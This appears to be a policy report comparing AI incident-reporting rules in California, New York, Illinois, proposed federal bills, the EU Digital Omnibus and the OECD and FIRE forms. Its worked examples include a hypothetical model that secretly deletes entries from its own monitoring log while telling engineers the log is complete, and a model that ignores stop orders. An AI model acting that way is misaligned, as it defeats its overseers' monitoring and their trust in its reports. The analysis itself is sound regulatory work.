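| What the deference clause replaces | The section on incident reports | The duty to report incidents | The whole Act |
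| Extra condition for deference | None | Copies of federal reports to New York | Equivalent independent audits |

The deference clauses differ more than the definitions do. A company that uses New York's clause must send the state a copy of each federal report when it sends the original. This avoids the problem with California's clause, which leaves the state agency without a report, and it adds very little work for the company because the copy needs no new form or legal analysis.

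Illinois's clause is broader but harder to use. It would let a company meet the whole Act through a federal standard, including the duties to publish safety plans and undergo audits, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. In California and New York, a company loses the benefit when the agency withdraws its designation of the federal standard, whereas the Illinois text mentions only the company's own withdrawal. If Congress weakened the standard, a company that had already made its declaration could therefore argue that it was still covered. The agency could reply that a standard it had removed from its website was no longer designated.

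None of the three clauses covers reports to a foreign authority, so a laboratory that has told the EU's AI Office about an incident still has to tell the states. Legislators have considered relying on foreign rules, however. A different Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from liability for certain harms if they published safety plans, and would treat them as having done so if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. That bill concerns lawsuits, but a clause on incident reports could work the same way.

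### One incident in three states

Suppose a laboratory sells access to a frontier model in all three states and also uses the model to write the laboratory's own software. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers find signs that the model has been deleting entries from the log used to monitor it, while telling them that the log is complete. The signs are strong enough for a reasonable belief that this is the kind of deception the laws cover. The engineers confirm the deception a week later.

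The laboratory must report to New York and Illinois by 09:00 on Thursday 4 March. Its report to California is due on 16 March if it "discovered" the incident when it found the signs, or on 23 March if it discovered the incident only when it confirmed them. By then the laboratory will already have written the same account for the other states, so California's longer deadline saves it almost no work.

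The laboratory owes one report to Cal OES, one to New York's office and two in Illinois. Three of these four reports are duplicates, because the definitions match and the required contents are nearly identical. Illinois could remove one by letting its two authorities share a portal. If the model also posed an imminent danger to people, the laboratory would have to give a 24-hour notice under each of the three laws. One call to the FBI might satisfy all three, since each law accepts notice to an appropriate authority with jurisdiction, but separate notices would bring the total to seven.

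The four reports take less work than the reporting in the Portuguese credit-scoring example, where the bank's lawyers had to assess one update under several different laws. Here, lawyers only have to decide whether the event is a critical safety incident, then send about a page of text to four addresses.

The duties could still diverge. New York's office might require more details than the other states do, or officials might disagree about what shows a "materially increased" risk. The states could also receive different information. If the laboratory reported its suspicion to New York and Illinois on 4 March and then found that a harmless software bug had deleted the entries, it would not have to report anything to California.

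The number of reports would also depend on how a new federal duty fitted with the state laws.

| Situation from 2027 | Reports on one incident |
|---|---|
| The three state laws alone | 4 |
| A federal duty as well, and no state defers to it | 5 |
| A federal duty, and only California defers | 4 |
| A federal duty, and all three states defer | 2, including the copy to New York |
| A federal duty that overrides all three state laws | 1 |

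### Three candidates for the federal standard

CIRCIA, the pending federal rule on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies, would meet even the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. It would probably still fail the states' tests, because it covers a different kind of event. If the laboratory had authorised its model to edit files, the deleted log entries might not count as a cyber incident. CIRCIA is also meant to address cyber threats generally rather than catastrophic risks from AI models. It is broader in one respect, since stolen weights could be reportable before anyone was hurt. A laboratory subject to CIRCIA would therefore have to file its report in addition to any state report.

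The Great American AI Act comes much closer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, developers would report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. They would have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury were imminent.

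These are California's deadlines, so Cal OES could accept them. The definition is harder to compare. It is stricter than the state laws in covering incidents where no one was hurt, but it leaves out models that deceive their developers. The laboratory in the example might have nothing to report to the federal government unless the deleted entries qualified under another category, perhaps loss of control. Cal OES would have to decide whether the wider coverage of near misses makes up for that omission. It might reasonably refuse to accept the draft, because deception is the only kind of incident that SB 53 requires a company to report before any harm occurs.

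New York and Illinois could more easily decide not to defer, since the draft's 15-day deadline is hardly "substantially equivalent" to their 72 hours. The draft might well satisfy Illinois's condition on audits, because it would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months. But because only California could defer, the laboratory would still file four reports, the same number as without a federal law.

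The draft would also exempt developers with yearly revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the states require any company that trains a frontier model to report incidents. For other developers, the draft could make hiding an incident much more expensive. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, describes the draft's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day as a vast increase. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks they may be less strict than the states' fines, because the state laws don't clearly limit what a company can owe for one day. IAPP seems to be right about late incident reports. If failing to report one incident counts as one violation, a large developer that stayed silent for 100 days would owe at most $1 million in California and up to $100 million under the draft.

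The deference clauses might never be used, however, because the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 most. Incident reports are hard to classify because the draft would leave alone state laws on what happens after a model's release. California could argue that a report about someone injured by a released model concerns its use, not its development. That argument would be much weaker for the laboratory's internal model. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", so it would remain law and could apply in full again after the three years.

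The third candidate is a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which summarises Politico's account, frontier developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and the bill would override state and local rules on such reports, public risk disclosures and outside audits.

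The bill would also require reports from outside evaluators, who would regularly assess each developer. If they found an imminent risk of a catastrophe, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could then learn of the danger before anyone was hurt. The 72-hour limit does not apply to developers' own incident reports. The developer would pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on their findings.

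The policy framework behind the bill limits its rules to the largest developers, according to the law firm Baker Botts' briefing *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The rules would cover a company only if it trained very large models and had either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. If the bill kept this limit but overrode state reporting duties for every developer, smaller companies with frontier models would have nobody to report to. If it overrode those duties only for the companies it covers, the states would still receive reports from the rest.

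That wording may change. After AI safety advocates heavily criticised the bill, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws because it was not precise enough, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cal OES would have to decide whether to defer to the federal duty if the new version left state incident laws in place, but not if it overrode them.

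### Deference and preemption

A state that defers to a federal standard keeps its own law but chooses to accept compliance with that standard. State officials judge whether the standard is good enough, each company decides whether to use it, and the state's attorney general can still sue. If Congress preempts the state law, the state can no longer enforce it, even if it objects. SB 53 allows deference to a federal standard, and it also preempts any rule that a California city or county has adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

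President Trump has also tried to remove state AI laws through the courts. His executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge those that may violate the Constitution, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). The order does not itself cancel any duty to report, so a company that stopped reporting because of it would be relying on a court to agree with the government later.

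The main argument for preemption is that companies should not have to follow a patchwork of rules. Anthropic (2025) made this argument even while endorsing SB 53, writing that it would prefer to address frontier safety at the federal level. For incident reports, the patchwork is still small because three states share one definition, but it could grow quickly. If every state copied Illinois, one incident would require a hundred reports, and each state could change its own form. A federal agency could also compare incidents with intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons programmes, which state officials rarely see.

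Opponents reply that preemption would also stop states from going further. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the Great American AI Act would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). For example, the draft would give a company 15 days to report an incident that New York would otherwise require it to report within 72 hours.

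Another objection is that states would give up working laws for a promise. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. The Senate also resisted preemption in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The three-year clause is much narrower than that ban, but it raises the same question of what states would get in return.

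Whether preemption is worth accepting depends largely on how strong the federal law is. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it harmful overall as written because of its preemption. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to CNA. Anthropic's own bill may not meet that condition. Bullock described it as "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House that summer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, warned that passing Anthropic's bill could block stronger regulation later.

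Deference avoids some of the risk of losing the state duties altogether, because a state can take it back. But a company can't plan around clauses that three agencies may never use, or may use differently. Even if all three deferred, three attorneys general could still sue over the same missed federal deadline. These problems seem smaller than the risk of losing the state duties, but they explain why companies would rather have one law from Congress.

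Some preemption proposals would make the states' approach national. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this would not be enough. SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions. It also sets no minimum safety standard and doesn't require a company that discovers a catastrophic risk to reduce it. Of these gaps, the lack of checking matters most for incident reports, because a model's attempt to deceive its developer may be visible only to the developer's own staff.

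The deference clause treats SB 53 as a minimum and accepts any stricter federal standard, so this criticism does not weaken the case for the clause. The Great American AI Act also addresses part of the criticism by adding licensed auditors and daily fines. One of the group's comparisons is out of date. The group praised New York's bill for requiring reasonable safeguards, but the amended law replaced that requirement with disclosure duties much like California's.

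The group's warning that federal law would be slow to update is harder to answer. State legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can revise a definition fairly easily, while Congress can take years even when most people agree on the change. The group therefore wants a federal agency to decide which incidents companies must report. If Congress wrote SB 53's four kinds of incident into federal law without giving an agency that power, and barred the states from adding to them, stolen model weights could stay off the list for years.

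## The European plan for a single-entry point, November 2025 to December 2026

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies report cyberattacks, outages and data breaches through one website instead of several. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run this single-entry point, which would pass each report to the right authorities. The plan is part of the Digital Omnibus, a draft law that would amend several data and cybersecurity laws. In October 2026 the EU's national governments rejected the central website in favour of an entry point in each country. The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Neither version appears to cover reports under the AI Act, which the EU amended separately through Regulation 2026/1744.

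### How one submission would reach several authorities

The proposal would add an Article 23a to NIS2, the main cybersecurity directive, requiring ENISA to build the portal. According to Kennedys, a company would submit its NIS2 report to the portal, ENISA would check the format, and the portal would forward the report to the national response team or authority that NIS2 already names. ENISA would provide only the technical service, so judging the incident would remain a national task. The portal would also accept the voluntary reports that NIS2 allows, such as those about near misses.

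The electricity supplier whose AI agent leaked customers' records and locked the billing system would log in to the portal once. It would enter the details NIS2 requires about the outage and those the GDPR requires about the leak, and the portal would send each part to the responsible authority.

Besides NIS2 and the GDPR, the plan covers DORA for financial firms, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive for essential services, and eIDAS, the EU's rules on electronic identity and signatures. *The digital omnibus and incident reporting*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also lists the Cyber Resilience Act. That Act already has its own platform, which had been open for less than three months by early December 2026. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, wants the EU to build on this platform (*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now*, 2026).

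Commission officials gave national governments more detail in February 2026, in slides that appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A company would be able to file a report in stages, retrieving what it had already entered and adding to it. Authorities could still give a case a number and offer the company help. Nobody had yet settled how to handle different languages, such as when a report in Portuguese goes to an official who reads only Spanish.

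### What would merge and what would stay separate

The portal would combine the reporting channels but would not change NIS2's triggers, required contents or deadlines. The supplier's lawyers would still have to read both laws before anyone could use the portal, and two authorities could still ask follow-up questions.

It is less certain whether the forms would merge. At a workshop in February, officials stressed common templates for NIS2, and alignment with DORA and the GDPR "to the extent possible". If the portal only displayed two long forms in sequence, it would save the supplier little more than a second login. Copying shared answers, such as the time of discovery, from one form to the other would save more work and prevent some of the contradictions that arise when two employees fill in separate forms.

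DIGITALEUROPE wants the EU to require a single template and align the deadlines, because the current mix of deadlines makes companies send premature updates. The Commission's plan leaves most of them unchanged.

| | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Where companies file | One EU portal | Entry point in each country |
| Who receives the report | The authorities each law already names | Same |
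| Triggers | Unchanged, except for a higher GDPR threshold | Same |
| Deadlines | Unchanged, except for 96 hours under the GDPR | Same |
| Forms | Common template for data breaches, others aligned where possible | Common template for data breaches, steps towards harmonising the rest |
| AI Act reports | Outside | Apparently outside |

### Why AI Act reports are outside

Taylor Wessing's list of affected laws does not include the AI Act, and DIGITALEUROPE asks the EU to add it. A software firm would therefore report a serious incident separately to the market surveillance authorities, even if it had just described the same fault on ENISA's portal. The firm might also wrongly assume that the portal report was enough.

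The plan most likely leaves out the AI Act's incident reports because the laws it covers concern the security of data and the continuity of services, and an AI system can do harm without compromising either. The timing probably mattered too, because the Commission was then proposing to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

Neither reason makes it technically hard to add the AI Act later. The Commission estimates in its slides that connecting another law would cost €500,000. The legal work would be harder, because which authority receives a report under the AI Act depends on the system and its provider.

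The benefit could be larger than for some of the laws already in the plan. If the software firm's hiring tool failed in four countries, the firm would have to file four nearly identical reports. A central portal is well suited to removing this duplication, since it would only have to send one report to all four authorities.

### Fewer reports under the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus would also change the GDPR's reporting duty. A company would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to result in a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling the people concerned. The company would have 96 hours to report instead of 72.

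This change would remove reports rather than combine them. If the supplier's agent sent one customer's bill to a stranger every week, each leak on its own might not pose a high risk, so the data protection authority might never learn that the leaks kept happening. Under the current rules, it probably would learn of them, unless the supplier could argue that a stranger having the bill was unlikely to cause any harm.

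The longer deadline also works against a single submission, because NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act would keep their 72-hour limits. A company would have to either give up the extra day or file twice.

The European Data Protection Board, in which national data protection authorities cooperate, would draft a common template for breach reports. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the Commission could then adopt the template, and a transitional clause would apply until the portal opened. In its clearest removal of a duplicate duty, the proposal would also repeal the breach notification rules in the ePrivacy Directive, an older law on electronic communications, because they overlap with NIS2 and the GDPR.

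Conventus Law criticises the proposal for leaving the duties of processors unchanged. The software firm that runs the agent would still have to tell the supplier about every breach, although the supplier would have to pass on only the most serious ones. The firm's broader duty has some value, because the supplier can't judge the risk of a breach it doesn't know about.

### What the portal would cost and save

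The Commission estimated that its digital proposals of November 2025 would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The estimate covers many changes besides the portal, such as simpler rules on data sharing, so it is a poor guide to how much the portal alone would save.

The February slides give the costs to public authorities but no figure for companies' savings. ENISA would need €6 million to develop the portal, €500,000 for each additional law and eight full-time staff to maintain it. These figures are based on experience with the Cyber Resilience Act's platform. The slides also refer to a DORA-mandated report on a single reporting hub for financial firms.

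For comparison, the Commission estimated that a national platform for two or three laws would cost a member state €150,000 to €1.5 million to set up, possibly more if it were complex, and would need two to four staff to maintain. Building one in all 27 countries would cost roughly €4 million to €40 million, and maintaining them would take 54 to 108 staff. This comparison probably makes the central portal look like better value than it is, because some countries already have a platform and would keep its staff in any case.

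Many governments complained that the Commission had not supported the Digital Omnibus with an impact assessment, according to the Council of the EU's note to EU ambassadors, *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026). Their complaint mainly concerned the GDPR, but it applies to the portal too. Nobody seems to have measured whether a second report takes a company twenty minutes or two days, and the case for the portal depends heavily on the answer.

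### Six governments object

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal in a joint paper of March 2026, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*. They support simpler reporting but think the portal would add complexity.

The governments argue, among other things, that the portal would add a layer to national systems that already work. National reporting duties would continue alongside the European ones, and companies would have to get used to a new procedure. They also point out that a report can be a request for help. National response teams assist the victims of an attack, and small companies in particular may find it easier to report something so sensitive to a team they know.

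In its February slides, the Commission had described the portal as a mere conduit that would leave direct contact between companies and national authorities intact, and had said that ENISA could connect existing national platforms to it. A Spanish company might then keep using the Spanish website. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about trust, but it makes the portal harder to build, since ENISA would have to connect many national systems and keep up with changes to each.

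The six governments also argue that most companies operate in only one or a few member states, so a European portal would complicate reporting for the majority. This is a good argument for national portals, but companies that operate in one country could still benefit from having a portal. For example, a hospital that operates only in Spain may have to report a ransomware attack under both NIS2 and the GDPR, and one Spanish website could take both reports. Companies that sell AI systems are more likely than hospitals to need a European portal, because they can easily offer the same software in every member state.

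Their third worry is security, because a portal that gathered reports from 27 countries would attract attackers, and a failure could disrupt reporting across the EU. Agenda Digitale, an Italian technology magazine, considers this risk especially serious because of Iranian cyber operations in early 2026. According to the Commission's slides, the portal could work without central storage and so have "no single point of failure".

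That reply answers only part of the objection. Without an archive, an intruder could not read old reports, but might still read new ones as they passed through or block them during a large attack. But EU governments have already accepted a similar risk with the Cyber Resilience Act's platform, which receives reports of flaws that criminals are exploiting and that manufacturers may not have fixed yet. Those reports are probably more useful to an attacker than a report about a past outage.

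The six governments proposed a public ENISA website, the "Single Information Point", instead of the portal. It would explain when, where and how to report each kind of incident, link to the national forms and let visitors browse anonymously. It would not accept reports, and the governments' suggested text would leave the underlying laws unchanged. The electricity supplier would have less research to do but would still have to file the same number of reports.

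The governments call this mapping of duties a first step towards aligning deadlines and templates, combining national channels where feasible, and agreeing on common definitions and a common set of data. They are right that shared definitions would save companies more work than a single entry point, because lawyers would have fewer questions to answer. But the paper sets no date for any of this, so a company that has to report an attack next year can't count on having shared definitions.

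### Banks and technology companies disagree

Financial firms doubt that the portal would simplify their duties, according to *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*, an article in the trade magazine Risk.net. Their doubt is understandable, because a bank already sends its DORA reports to one supervisor on a common EU template. The portal would change where the bank sends these reports but not how many it has to write. The bank would benefit mainly when it also had to report under another law, such as the GDPR. Trouble logging in to a new portal would also use up part of the four hours it has for its first DORA notification. Agenda Digitale reports that financial trade associations lean towards the six governments' position.

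Technology companies mostly want the central portal. In May 2026 industry associations complained that the Council was replacing it with "fragmented and overlapping national reporting channels", in a statement on the website of the software industry group BSA. Companies that sell software throughout the EU would gain most from a central portal, while a bank with one main supervisor would gain much less.

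### The Council's alternative

The Digital Omnibus needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws. The six governments represent about 64% of the EU's population, and four governments representing more than 35% can block a proposal in the Council. They had begun to coordinate early. Germany wrote in its comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) that it had worked out its draft with France, Italy and the Netherlands.

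Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, moved most of the way towards the six governments' position. Its draft of 21 May kept only an information point at ENISA but required every member state to set up a national entry point, whereas the six governments' paper had only encouraged countries to combine their channels. The Dutch government told its parliament in June that a majority of member states seemed to favour national reporting structures and an EU information point. It added that it could also accept a compulsory national entry point if countries stayed free to fit it to their existing structures.

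A note by the Cypriot chair, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), explains the four articles in the next draft:

- Article 23a creates the ENISA information point. The chair removed a reference to help guides and tutorials, which small companies might have found useful.
- Article 23b requires the national entry points. It lists core tasks and optional ones, and lets each country fit the entry point to its own authorities. ENISA would also develop open-source software that countries could use.
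- Article 23c deals with harmonising the rules on notifications. The chair replaced the phrase "unified approach" with "further harmonisation".
- Article 23d deals with incidents that cross borders. Each country keeps control over what information it shares and who can see it.

Under Article 23b, member states would only have to "endeavour" to make their entry points work together, so a company that works in several countries might still have to file the same report in each one. The chair had also asked ambassadors whether to allow several reporting points within one country. If the final law allowed that, a company might have no single place to file even in its home country.

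Cyprus, then chairing the Council, planned to seek the ambassadors' approval on 26 June, according to *Voortgang onderhandelingen Omnibus Digitaal* (2026), a Dutch ministry memo by the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering. But Germany and seven other countries asked for more time to study the whole package, and the item came off the agenda, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article by the Czech technology association AAVIT. Ireland took over the chair in July, and the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October.

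That position keeps the main features of the June draft. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes national entry points for reports under different EU laws, an EU information point, a more harmonised framework for notifications and clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* attributes the preference for national portals to differences between member states' laws. Those differences also make reporting in several countries laborious, and national portals work around them more than they reduce them.

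The Council accepted both of the Commission's main changes to data breach reporting. Companies would report only breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The Cypriot chair had at first kept the limit at 72 hours so that authorities would hear quickly about leaks of highly sensitive data, but raised it in June after several governments asked for more simplification.

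### The credit-scoring example again

If the Commission's portal had existed in March 2028, it would have changed little in the Portuguese credit-scoring case. The bank could have combined its DORA report on the outage with its GDPR report on the leak, reducing the eleven filings to ten. The software firm's report under the Cyber Resilience Act would stay separate because it comes from a different company. The other eight filings, including all six duplicates, fall under the AI Act. Under the Council's plan, a Portuguese entry point would give the same result if it accepted both of the bank's reports. The plans would differ much more if they covered the AI Act. Each company could then use a central portal to send one filing about the events of March and another about the refused loans, for a total of four. With national entry points that did not exchange reports, each company would have to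 repeat both filings in Spain, for a total of eight.

### Parliament and the timetable

Parliament does not appear to have adopted a position by early December 2026. On 17 March it published a non-binding briefing for its members on the single-entry point, which the law firm Alston & Bird took as a sign of continued momentum for an EU-wide portal. On 25 June the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that includes cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

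The political groups disagree about the package as a whole. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* cites a privacy campaign group as saying that most centre-right members have tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members have defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. These divisions mainly concern personal data, so a member who opposes the GDPR changes could still want the central portal. But the portal and the GDPR changes are in the same draft law, so the portal may have to wait until Parliament settles the dispute over data.

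Negotiations between Parliament and the Council can start only once Parliament has a position. In March 2026 the EU's heads of government asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year. The Digital Omnibus will almost certainly miss that deadline.

Under the Commission's proposal, ENISA would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to build the portal and test it for each law it covers. If the Commission found the portal unreliable or insecure, companies' duty to use it could start after 24 months instead. Even if the law entered into force on 1 January 2027, which is no longer realistic, that duty would not begin until July 2028. By then, providers of new hiring and credit-scoring tools would have been reporting under the AI Act for seven months.

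## Common forms and comparisons between countries, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 the OECD published an AI incident reporting form that any government could adopt. International financial regulators finished a similar form for banks a month later, and Britain has since based much of its own form on theirs. Such forms can reduce the work of reporting only where a law requires a report, and two studies from 2026 show how often no law does.

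### The OECD's form

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The four kinds of harm resemble those in the AI Act, but the threshold is much lower. Any injury counts, and so does a temporary disruption of critical infrastructure, so the incident in which the electricity supplier's AI agent locked the billing system might well qualify. The definition also covers breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. An event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms is an "AI hazard", which people can report on the same form.

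To choose the fields, the OECD collected 88 candidates from four sources: its own scheme for classifying AI systems, a public database of AI incidents, a portal for product recalls, and its AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers incidents from news stories. It kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others that it considered necessary, for a total of 29.

Only seven fields are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional. Requiring so few fields makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a rejected job applicant may not know which software rejected her. Seven would be too few for a company's report to a regulator, and Perset and colleagues accept that some users of the framework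 may want to make more fields mandatory.

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) set out what a company's mandatory report should contain and suggested that the same list should inform voluntary reports and reports from the public.

No country appears to have adopted the OECD's form as an official form by early December 2026. The OECD planned to let people submit incidents to its monitor through the form, and to label incidents from the news with the same fields.

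### One record for Brussels and California

Suppose a laboratory's frontier model runs the robots in a Spanish warehouse. The model does not stop when ordered, its operators lose control of it, and a robot puts a worker in hospital. If the laboratory has signed the EU's code of practice, it has 15 days to report the injury to the AI Office. It also has 15 days to report the incident to Cal OES, because the loss of control injured someone.

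The table shows how far one record on the OECD's form would go towards the first report to each authority.

| Information | OECD form | AI Office | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Optional | Required | Required |
| What happened | Mandatory | Required | Required, briefly |
| Name of the model | Optional | Required | Not listed |
| Type of harm | Mandatory | Required | Only to show why the event qualifies |
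| The company's response | Optional | Required | Not listed |
| Recommendations to the authorities | No field | Required | Not listed |
| Why the event meets the legal definition | No field | Not listed | Required |
| Whether the company was using the model internally | No field | Not listed | Required |

The laboratory could write most of both reports once and put the rest in the form's field for additional information. This would save only a little work, however, because California's report is short. Someone who had finished the European report could write the Californian one in a few more sentences.

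A single record is less useful when only one of the laws applies. The laboratory whose model secretly deleted entries from its monitoring log could describe this on the OECD's form as a hazard. SB 53 would require a report, but the AI Act probably would not, since nobody was harmed and no weights were stolen. The hiring tool that rejects everyone over fifty fits the OECD's definition of an incident. The AI Act will cover new tools of this kind from December 2027, but SB 53 does not cover them.

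### What happened when financial regulators tried this

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which national financial authorities coordinate their policies, published its form, the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025), in April 2025. It defines 87 items of information, and each authority can choose to leave out 39 of them. According to a summary by the Bank for International Settlements, also titled *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), the items cover four subjects: who is reporting to whom, what happened, how much damage it did, and what caused it. FIRE covers accidents as well as attacks, so a bank could use it to report that its credit-scoring program had crashed.

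FIRE does not set common triggers or deadlines. Authorities can adopt all of it, part of it or none. The FSB points out that FIRE could be useful even if no authority adopted it, because a bank could keep one record in that format and translate it into each regulator's form. A laboratory could do the same with the OECD's form.

Britain is the clearest example of FIRE's uptake. In March 2026 three authorities adopted joint rules for reporting incidents: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and markets; and the Bank of England. According to the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026), from 18 March 2027 a firm will make one submission, whichever of the three it has to inform. Several fields in the submission follow FIRE, including those for an incident's severity and how the firm discovered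 it, according to the FCA's *Summary of the changes to the Reporting Fields Document post-consultation*.

The new form should take firms less work than the one the regulators first proposed. The PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) replaced the proposed three reports per incident with a single report that the firm updates. About 90% of firms will use a short version with ten required questions, according to the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026).

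The British authorities agreed on more than a common form. The FCA and the PRA first proposed different definitions of an incident, but settled on one after firms objected. They also share a portal and, except for payment companies, a timetable. Without a shared definition and timetable, a bank could have filled in identical forms on different days for different events.

The triggers still differ because each authority is concerned with risks to its own objectives. The FCA looks for harm to consumers, for example, while the PRA looks for threats to a firm's soundness. On the form, the firm selects which triggers the incident has met and which authorities should receive the report. A British bank therefore has to check an incident against several triggers, but it needs to submit only one report if the incident meets two of them.

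A common form can merge reports with different triggers when one company meets both triggers with the same event at about the same time. In the Portuguese credit-scoring case, the bank learned of the outage on 7 March but did not learn of the unfair refusals until 5 April, and the software firm held the explanation for both. A common form filed in March could not have covered the refusals. When only one trigger is met, as with the deleted log entries, there is no second report to merge.

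The British arrangement also covers only financial regulators. The form has an optional field where a bank can list other bodies it has told, such as the data protection regulator, but the bank still has to file with that regulator separately. The new rules do not cover near misses, although the FCA reminds firms that they may need to report them through existing channels.

It is too early to know how much work the British form will save. Several firms told the PRA that the costs might exceed the benefits, and some said that complying with DORA, the EU's equivalent law, had cost much more than the PRA's estimate for its own rules. The PRA kept its estimate because the firms had not supplied new figures. The FCA plans a review two years after the rules start.

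### Most triggers wait for harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must already have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The wording of the form is not one of these choices, so a country that adopted all 29 of the OECD's fields would still have to make most of them.

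Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied the choice about harm most closely, in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases. They compared their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53 by reading the two laws, as of April 2026, but did not test the laws on the same cases.

The criteria are a series of questions. The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether the subject is excluded, as military uses often are. The third is whether the event is one of the few that should count before anyone proves harm, such as help with a biological weapon, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. The fourth is whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents. The rest concern the kind, severity and reversibility of the harm, its spread across borders, and whether a near miss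 has exposed a fault that exists elsewhere.

For each case, the researchers asked which question would have raised the alarm and what evidence was available at the time. They then changed some of the facts, such as the number of countries affected. Five cases called for an international response, including a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Two called for an alert, and three were discarded under the criteria.

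One discarded case fits the criteria awkwardly. Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The criteria include a question about near misses, which does not require proof of harm, but an event can fail the first question, on whether AI played a part, before anyone reaches it.

Gomez and colleagues found that SB 53 and the AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. The exceptions are SB 53's rule on deception and, in part, the AI Act's rule on fundamental rights. SB 53's gap in covering stolen model weights is slightly wider than they describe, because they quote the definition from the law's whistleblower provisions instead of the narrower one that applies to companies' reports.

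They would require reports before harm when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox. This rule seems a good model for stolen weights, which are easy to recognise and hard to recover. It would be harder to apply to conversations about dangerous chemicals, because an AI laboratory may see many of them and most will come from students.

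### No rule for adding up small incidents

Gomez and colleagues argue that both laws need a rule for combining small incidents. Their example is Grok, a chatbot that people used to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might seem a moderate harm on its own, so a company that assessed them one by one might never reach the threshold for a report.

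Financial law already provides for linked incidents. DORA requires firms to add up incidents that share a root cause, and the new British definition covers "a series of linked events". EU medical device law has a similar rule for increases in less serious incidents. The OECD's definition also allows for a series of events, so one record could describe all the images, but the OECD's form does not require anyone to count them.

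Gomez and colleagues write that the images, counted together, would reach the fourth or fifth level on their five-level severity scale. They also write that the case did not reach the fourth level in any single category of harm, because the scale has no good measure of distress or lost dignity. Their decision to escalate the case is easy to defend, but it seems to have depended more on judgement than on the scale.

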